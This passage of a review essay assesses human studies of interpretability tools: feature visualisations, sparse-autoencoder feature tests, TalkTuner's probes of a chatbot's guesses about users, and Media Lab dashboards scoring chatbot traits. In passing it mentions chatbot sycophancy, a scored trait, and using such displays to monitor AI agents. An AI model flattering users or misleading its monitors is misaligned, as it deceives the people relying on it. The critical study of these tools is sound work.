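The paper's last argument is a mathematical proof that applies to any method based on finding the image that activates a unit most. Suppose two units both reach their maximum activation of 10 for the same picture of a dog's face and their minimum of 0 for the same blank image. When shown only a dog's eye, one unit has an activation of 9 and the other 1. Their feature visualisations are identical, so nobody could use the pictures to tell the units apart.

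A person who knows only that a unit's activation is between 0 and 10 can guess 5 and never be wrong by more than 5. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. Whatever rule the person uses, there is some possible unit with the same pictures for which the rule is wrong by at least 5 on some image. The pictures can't even guarantee a correct answer about whether an image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible only for extremely simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

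The proof is consistent with the experiments, in which people did better than chance, because it concerns the worst case among all possible networks, while the experiments measured averages on networks trained on real photographs. These networks often have units that respond to recognisable things, so a picture of what activates a unit most is a reasonable clue to its behaviour. But the proof means that the clue can fail without warning. Geirhos and colleagues sensibly recommend using the pictures to come up with ideas about a unit, not to confirm them.

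This argument also partly applies to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. But a gallery can add photographs that activate the unit moderately or weakly, which a method that searches only for the maximum can't supply.

### Features instead of single units

Most of these experiments tested single units, which may respond to several unrelated things. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better with features from a dictionary learned by a method similar to a sparse autoencoder. Across three experiments, 481 people did the forced-choice task with either units or features from two networks. The researchers also added a control to stop people from relying on differences in subject matter between the two sets of references.

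People did better with the features, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar result for AlexNet, using directions found by a standard statistical method. This is some of the best evidence from human studies for the idea behind feature catalogues. It doesn't settle the recent argument about neurons in language models, because those neurons may be easier to interpret than units in these older image networks.

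In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people couldn't solve by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heat maps for a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 377 people and six networks.

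On the clicking task, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, people's typical scores ranged from 71 for the network DINOv2 to 86 for ViT-B, a network trained on labelled photographs. People scored lower on all four networks trained with newer methods than on ViT-B. They did best when a feature was active in a small, definite region, such as a wheel, rather than across the whole scene.

People were also most confident about DINOv2, with an average rating of 3.68, although it had the lowest clicking score and their descriptions of its features agreed with one another the least. This is poor calibration, but average confidence ranged only from 3.38 to 3.68 across the networks, so it is fairer to call confidence an almost useless guide to understanding than a misleading one.

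Human tests like these are expensive, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) found that a measure of image similarity predicts the human forced-choice results well. But the measure has the same flaws as the task, including the shortcut.

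In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) took the usual method for scoring automated labels, adapted it to images, and checked it in a user study. The standard measures of a sparse autoencoder's interpretability did not agree with this score or with one another. A gallery could therefore rank well on one of these measures and still confuse people.

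### From photographs to text

The closest test for language models, in Paulo and Belrose's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), uses a different puzzle. They chose 56 features from sparse autoencoders for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. For each puzzle, they took four short texts where a feature was active and one where it wasn't, highlighted some words in all five, and asked which text was the odd one out. They didn't use labels, so a bad label couldn't affect the result.

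People found the odd text 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts were among the feature's strongest. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. By the same rough formula as before, they knew the answer in 56% of all cases and 73% of those with the strongest texts. A third of the features scored above 80%, but about one in seven scored below 30%, barely better than chance. So someone browsing a catalogue can't assume from a good average that the feature on the screen is a good one.

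Unfortunately, the participants were the researchers themselves, who knew what features were and had good reason to concentrate. Even so, this is better than Anthropic's earlier test of text features, in which a single author rated all 162 units and features, as Colin and colleagues point out.

In the image experiments, photographs were consistently at least as helpful as synthetic images. This is the most encouraging result for feature dashboards, because their examples are real texts, which are more like the photographs. Dashboards also show many examples instead of one, a change that considerably improved people's scores in the experiments.

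The sharp fall on less extreme photographs is more worrying. It suggests that visitors to Neuronpedia who read only a feature's top examples will often be wrong about ordinary sentences. Like those visitors, people in the image experiments had to learn from the strongest examples and then judge weaker ones. Paulo and Belrose scored well above chance even on texts where a feature was only weakly active, but the four matching texts in their puzzle all activated the feature about equally strongly. They never had to judge a weaker text after seeing only the strongest, so the image result is the better guide.

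Experts might have an advantage over lay people with text, even if they have none with pictures. Almost anyone can see that nine photographs all contain wheels, but nine passages take longer to read, and some features are active on computer code, chemistry or languages the visitor doesn't know. Participants in the image experiments also did practice trials, and in several studies they found out after every answer whether they were right. Neuronpedia's test box can provide the same feedback, but only to visitors who guess before they press the button.

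All these tests with photographs and texts are about what activates a unit or feature, so even a perfect score would not show that someone knows how it affects the output. Oikarinen notes in *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) that rigorous tests of explanations of those effects will need different methods. The steering experiments showed that someone can know exactly when a feature is active and still be wrong about what it makes a model write.

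## Do displays of a chatbot's internal state help ordinary users judge it?

Some researchers have put readings of a model's internal state next to the chat window for people to use while they chat. Users mostly like these displays, and there is some evidence that the displays change how people rate a chatbot. It is much less clear that the ratings become more accurate.

### Showing people what the model guesses about them

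TalkTuner, a 2024 prototype, grew out of an exchange that Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard, had with ChatGPT in 2023. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) recounts that she asked in Portuguese what she should wear to a formal work event, and ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman. Viégas and her colleague Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the model had an internal representation of the user's gender, and what else it might be inferring about the user.

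Their lab built TalkTuner on an open Llama model from Meta. A panel beside the chat shows the model's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and social class, with its confidence in each, and updates them during the conversation. Weaver writes that mentioning a transistor radio might be enough to make the model guess "older adult". Users can also change a guess and see whether the answers change.

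The guesses come from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one attribute from a model's activations. Each probe learns a direction in those activations, which researchers can also use to steer the model when a user changes a guess.

The lab tried TalkTuner with 19 students. They liked seeing the guesses, felt more in control and noticed some biased answers. Seven said explicitly that the dashboard made the system more transparent. Some were uncomfortable with a chatbot analysing them, though one said that if the model was always guessing, it would be better to be able to see and adjust the guesses.

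TalkTuner's guesses are easier to check than a feature dashboard because people already know their own age and education, so they can see at once when a guess is wrong. But they can't tell whether the error comes from the model or from the probe reading its internal state. Changing a guess helps a little, because if the answers change to match, the direction being adjusted at least affects what the model writes. The students' sense of control doesn't show how well they could predict those changes.

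In her December 2024 talk *AI Dashboard Design*, Viégas argued that interpretability can make neural networks safer and more effective only if lay users have access to it as well as experts. She and Wattenberg argued in a Harvard talk in March 2025, summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *How Do AI Chatbots See Us?* (2025), that this kind of transparency can help people use AI more effectively, safely and enjoyably. The 19 students' reactions are better evidence that it makes AI more enjoyable to use than that it makes people's use of AI safer or more effective.

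The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain then wrote about the dashboard in *The Atlantic*. Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing* published a note in which he presented the dashboard as a follow-up to Golden Gate Claude and said it was weird to watch the dials turn. His article was mainly about policy. Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) quotes his suggestion that if people can measure a model's stereotypes accurately, they can try to make it "believe" something else.

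Measuring a chatbot's internal state accurately is the difficult part. At a 2025 workshop that Weaver describes, participants worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that simple interfaces can obscure a complex system. A probe trained on invented conversations might associate transistor radios with old age only because their writer did. One proposal from the workshop was to use real conversations as well.

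### How to calculate a trait score

At the MIT Media Lab, Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn have tested displays of the chatbot's own traits, such as empathy and sycophancy. For each trait they first need a direction. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had a small Llama model answer 40 questions about situations such as a friend losing a job. It answered under instructions to be compassionate and again under instructions to be detached. After another language model had filtered out replies that didn't show the intended trait, the researchers calculated

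trait direction = average activation on compassionate replies − average activation on detached replies

To score a new chatbot, they take the activation at the end of its instructions and project it onto this direction, which means measuring how far it points that way:

score = (activation · direction) ÷ length of the direction

The dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the compassionate replies average (3, 5) and the detached ones (0, 1). The direction is (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A chatbot with an activation of (2, 1) then scores (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.

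These scores have a different range for each trait, so the researchers divide them by the highest score they could get from instructions written to bring out the trait. If the highest score was 4, a chatbot's score of 2 becomes 0.5, and the display shows it as 50% "empathetic". They divide negative scores by the size of the lowest score and show the result under the opposite label, so a result of −0.3 appears as 30% "unempathetic".

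The researchers checked the scores by having Claude write instructions for five levels of each trait. If the scores work, they should rise in a straight line with the level. The fit was good for five of the eight traits (R² between 0.73 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect line), moderate for sycophancy and encouragement, and poor for hallucination (0.34).

Even a perfect linear fit wouldn't show that zero is neutral, because subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change R². In the example above, the average detached reply scores (0 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 0.8. After dividing by 4, the display would show it as 20% "empathetic", although the researchers had asked for a cold reply. A change in a score is therefore easier to interpret than whether it is positive or negative.

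### A popular display that changed little

In the 2025 study, researchers recruited 80 American adults online and asked them to write instructions for a chatbot that would support people through difficult times. Participants predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each trait, then chatted with it for up to ten minutes and could revise the instructions. Before chatting, 42 participants saw the chatbot's trait scores in a sunburst chart, where longer wedges stand for stronger traits. The other 38 saw only trait definitions.

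Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 trait labels that the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be less sycophantic and more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated. Their biggest error was greatly underestimating how serious the chatbots would be.

Participants did better than this suggests. Their predictions were positively correlated with the scores for all 15 labels, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, so they had a fair idea of which instructions would produce a more empathetic chatbot. They misjudged the exact level, but 50% "empathetic" means half the highest score from the researchers' own test instructions, and participants had no way of knowing what that looked like. Karny and colleagues also acknowledge that their rating scale may have made the predictions look too extreme.

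The display had no measurable effect on the chatbots people made. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and the finished chatbots had similar scores. The display also didn't make people more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The study provides less evidence on whether their predictions improved, because participants predicted the traits only before seeing the display.

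People still liked the display, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05. The researchers suggest that the task may have been too easy for the display to matter, or that people needed more practice. Both explanations are plausible. One participant did notice that the chart showed little priority for honesty despite explicit instructions to be truthful, and the chatbot then gave false information. But this is one person's account, and it involves the kind of trait that the scores measured least well.

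The result that attracted the most attention was that participants who saw the display reported trusting the chatbot more. They rated their trust at 5.60 out of 7 afterwards, compared with 5.13 for the others, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. A difference at least this large would be fairly unlikely if the display had no effect (p = .042).

However, the group that saw the display was already somewhat more trusting beforehand. The paper's test statistics imply an initial gap of about 0.29 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain. The change in trust did not differ clearly between the groups (p = .437). The researchers also made ten comparisons of this kind between the groups' questionnaire answers, and only the one for trust afterwards had a p-value below the usual threshold of .05. If nothing had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one p-value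 would fall below .05 about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

The study is weak evidence that the display raised trust. Pataranutaporn, Baez and Karny nevertheless state on the lab's web page about *Neural Transparency* that the display "significantly increased user trust". If they are right, this isn't obviously good, since people would be trusting their chatbots more without having made them any better.

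### A display that follows the conversation

The team's next study was larger and closer to a real test of understanding. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, had 246 people each chat for ten minutes with two chatbots based on Llama 3.1 8B. One was an ordinary assistant, and the other was a bold character willing to play any role. Half of the design was a baseline, because nobody saw a display during their first chat. During the second:

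- 81 people again saw only definitions of six traits.
- 85 saw a sunburst chart based on the chatbot's instructions, which stayed the same throughout.
- 80 saw a chart that updated after each message, along with a graph of how a trait had changed and a notice about the biggest change.

The new scores come from the last token of the user's message, just before the chatbot replies. The researchers divide by the squared length of the direction instead of its length, but the later rescaling cancels out the difference. This time the straight-line fit was at least 0.90 for all six traits.

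Participants rated the traits from −10 to 10 before and after each chat. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and calculated

error = √(average of (rating − score)² over the six traits)

Someone who rated three traits 0.6 too high and the other three exactly right would have an error of √0.18 ≈ 0.42. Typical errors in the first chat were between 0.6 and 0.7.

In the second chat, people with either display had lower errors than people without one:

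| When people rated the chatbot | Score used as the right answer | Effect of having a display (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Before chatting | Based on the instructions alone | −0.49 |
| After chatting | Based on the instructions alone | −0.34 |
| After chatting | At the last message | −0.35 |
| After chatting | Average over the chat | −0.36 |

The effect on the main measure, in the last row, was modest at −0.36. If the errors were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen person with a display would have a lower error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if displays made no difference. The benefit was mostly limited to the role-playing chatbot, whose scores varied more.

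The updating display did better than the fixed one on the main measure (d = −0.32, p = .037), but was not clearly better on the other two measures taken after the chat. The researchers had not registered their predictions in advance, so this result especially needs repeating. People found the updating display more innovative and the fixed one clearer.

Over the study, people who never saw a display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and their trust rose by 0.27 points. Neither confidence nor trust rose significantly among people who saw a display. Karny and colleagues think the displays kept people from becoming overconfident. They may be right, but a significant rise in one group and no significant rise in the others doesn't establish that the groups differ. The trust result is also in the opposite direction from the 2025 study's,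 so it is too early to say whether such displays generally raise or lower trust.

### Better judgement, or agreement with the display?

Lower errors don't necessarily show better judgement, because the right answer was the same internal score that the displays were based on. If the researchers had replaced the empathy score with random numbers, both in the display and as the right answer, people who followed the display would still have had lower errors without learning anything about empathy.

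The problem is most obvious in the ratings people made before chatting, where the display had its largest effect. The chart was next to the rating form and already contained the answer. The researchers reasonably treat this rating as a check that people could read the chart. But the effect was only half a standard deviation, so many participants evidently didn't just copy the answer.

Karny and colleagues reply that people couldn't have simply read off the answers for the ratings after the chat, because they had to judge the whole conversation by combining what they had seen over many messages. The results give this some support. If people had just copied the final chart, the updating display should have helped most when the last score was the right answer, but in those cases it had no clear advantage over the fixed display.

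But the reply answers only the simplest version of the objection. Someone could watch the empathy reading for ten minutes, estimate its average and ignore everything the chatbot wrote. That takes some mental effort and would produce a low error, but the person would have learned about the display, not the chatbot's responses.

The display could also have lowered errors by teaching people how to use the scale. If a trait's score is 0.3, someone who correctly sees that the trait is present but rates it 0.9 is off by 0.6, while someone who has no idea and rates it zero is off by only 0.3. A chart full of short wedges might discourage extreme ratings without helping anyone understand the chatbot.

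One participant, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 had the updating display but preferred to judge the replies by reading them. P224 described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy, but the empathy score was negative at every message, with an average of −0.38.

The researchers present this as a failure to use the display. They acknowledge that the replies read as supportive, but argue that activations can reveal tendencies that don't show in the text. This is a reasonable worry with sycophancy, since a model could be disposed to agree with a user and still write a reply that sounds objective. It is harder to see what hidden coldness would mean in a chatbot that gives kind and helpful advice.

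Alternatively, P224 may have been right, and the score may have been a poor measure of how the chatbot behaved. The score is based on the chatbot's state before it replies, so at best it predicts what the chatbot will write. Zero may also not be the neutral point. The researchers describe two other people's chats in which the empathy score was mostly negative, averaging −0.51 and −0.46 over nine messages. Llama may have been cold in all three conversations, or ordinary conversation may tend to score below zero.

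The first chat, which had no display, gives another reason to doubt the scores. People's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of chatting than before. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing chatbot. Karny and colleagues conclude that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't help people understand its underlying behaviour. But if the scores were a good guide to how a chatbot behaves, watching it behave should normally bring people's ratings closer to them, so the rise in error is at least as much a reason to question the scores as to question people's judgement.

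The best evidence on the other side comes from a participant called P146, whose fixed display showed a slightly empathetic chatbot, at 0.08. After P146 changed the subject to retirement savings, the score fell to −0.65 and stayed low. P146 couldn't see this, but still found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. This rating can't be deference to the display, so the score must sometimes track something that people notice in the replies. However, the researchers chose this case because of where P146's error fell in the group, so it can't show how often this happens.

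One way to check the display is to ask people who haven't seen any scores to read the conversations and rate the replies. The existing checks don't do this. Three people rated 60 of the instructions that Claude had written for the different trait levels, and were off by about one point out of ten on average, but they didn't rate the chatbot's replies. If independent readers also found P224's chatbot kind, the display would have been misleading, whereas if they found it subtly dismissive, P224 would have missed something.

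Other research has used a more independent standard. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) compared lay people's judgements of an AI system that classifies skin lesions with the system's actual performance on the cases they had seen. Participants were paid a bonus for accurate estimates of its quality, whether high or low. The image experiments, like the Media Lab study, treated a unit's activation as the right answer, but people never saw the activation for the photographs they were judging.

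Another useful test would be to show some people a false score. If their ratings followed it even when the replies clearly contradicted it, at least some of the benefit in the 2026 study probably came from deference to the score. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could display less sycophancy than it measures to make its product look safer, and that people might come to depend on such displays instead of their own judgement. Given these risks, P224's habit of reading the replies seems fairly sensible.

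The researchers think Neuronpedia's Assistant Axis demo, which follows a model along a single direction, shows too little for users to judge the traits that matter to them. They also suggest that a future dashboard could help people monitor AI agents on long tasks. A wrong reading there could lead someone to stop a harmless agent or trust a dangerous one, so checking the scores against behaviour would matter even more.

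### Giving people a slider

Another approach lets people set the strength of an internal direction themselves and judge the result. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 people and Gemma-2-9B. Each person used four versions of a chatbot to plan things like gifts, holidays and restaurant meals. In the first, a slider from −100 to 100 steered the recommendations, for example from budget to luxury. The second set the steering strength by asking people to choose between sample answers, and the third adjusted it in response to their comments. The fourth was an ordinary chatbot that people could only prompt.

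The slider worked moderately well. Its setting had a correlation of 0.54 with how strongly the replies expressed the preference, which the researchers measured by comparing the replies with Yelp reviews of, say, cheap and expensive places. More importantly, the replies matched what people had said they liked before they started:

| Version | Correlation between people's preferences and the replies |
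|---|---|
| Choosing between samples | 0.59 |
| Slider | 0.46 |
| Adjusting to comments | 0.26 |
| Prompting only | 0.11 |

The first two correlations were statistically significant. Prompting beat steering in the earlier comparisons, but those prompts named the concept. Here, the ordinary chatbot had no information about people's tastes unless they thought to mention them. The slider helps by reminding people to state a preference and making it easy to do so. A form with the question "How much do you want to spend?" might do the same without changing the model's activations.

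The version that asked people to choose between samples had the best match because users corrected the chatbot in words. Its steering strength had almost no correlation with the replies (0.04). In one case it settled on a strong preference for budget gifts, and the user repeatedly asked for luxury ones until the chatbot complied. People could tell from the replies that something was wrong and fix it without seeing the model's internal state.

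Despite the better-matched replies, the versions didn't differ significantly in satisfaction, sense of control or how likely people were to use them again. But 14 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. People expected the steered versions to be better at remembering their preferences, and each person's highest rating for future use went to one of the three steered versions. If they had picked among the four versions at random, that would happen only 1.8% of the time (0.75¹⁴). The top ratings were split six, five and three among the steered versions, so no one design was best for everybody.

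The interviews help explain the split. Some people enjoyed direct control, while others wanted the chatbot to work out their preferences itself. One participant felt judged when the chatbot inferred a preference they hadn't intended, and others wanted to edit what it had learned. TalkTuner's users wanted something similar. People seem to value being able to correct a model's guesses about them, whether or not a display helps them understand how the model works.

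### When explanations make people defer

The Media Lab studies can't show whether people make better decisions when they have more insight into an AI system. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, a Delft University of Technology study with 306 people and a system that judges loan applications. The explanations included which facts about the applicant mattered most and what would have changed the result. They didn't show a chatbot's activations, so the study is only indirect evidence about displays like TalkTuner.

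Participants judged ten applications. For each one, they decided alone, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their decision. One group got only the advice, while the other four groups could also explore explanations on a dashboard or through one of three chat interfaces.

| Average result | Advice only | Advice and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision agreed with the AI | 74% | 85–89% |
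| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 48–60% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 11–29% |
| Final decision was correct | 62% | 63–67% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the improvement in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant. The 11% figure comes from the most fluent interface, in which a language model answered questions about the loan system in ordinary sentences. People who used it gave up nearly nine out of ten of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. They also understood less well which facts the system relied on than people given the other explanations, even though they spent about an hour on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those who got only advice.

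He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, the overconfidence that Rozenblit and Keil found when they asked people how well they understood things like zippers and can openers. Most groups given explanations did rate the system as easier to understand and predict than the group without them. But the illusion is only a plausible interpretation, because the study didn't ask people to explain the system and then rate their understanding again. People may also have been tired after a long session or taken the explanations as a sign that the system was competent.

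Deferring to the AI did people little harm here. The AI was right 70% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have done better than the average person in any of the groups. But the same habit would have hurt them if the AI had been less accurate than they were, and their experience with the explanations gave them little protection against that.

The loan explanations accompanied advice that people could accept or reject, while a display of a chatbot's traits can warn people against the chatbot, for example by showing that it is being sycophantic. A user who trusts the display might therefore rely on the chatbot less. The mistake equivalent to accepting bad loan advice would be to abandon a correct impression of the replies because the display contradicts it. To measure that, researchers would need conversations in which they know the display is wrong, just as the Delft team needed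 loan applications that the AI had misjudged.
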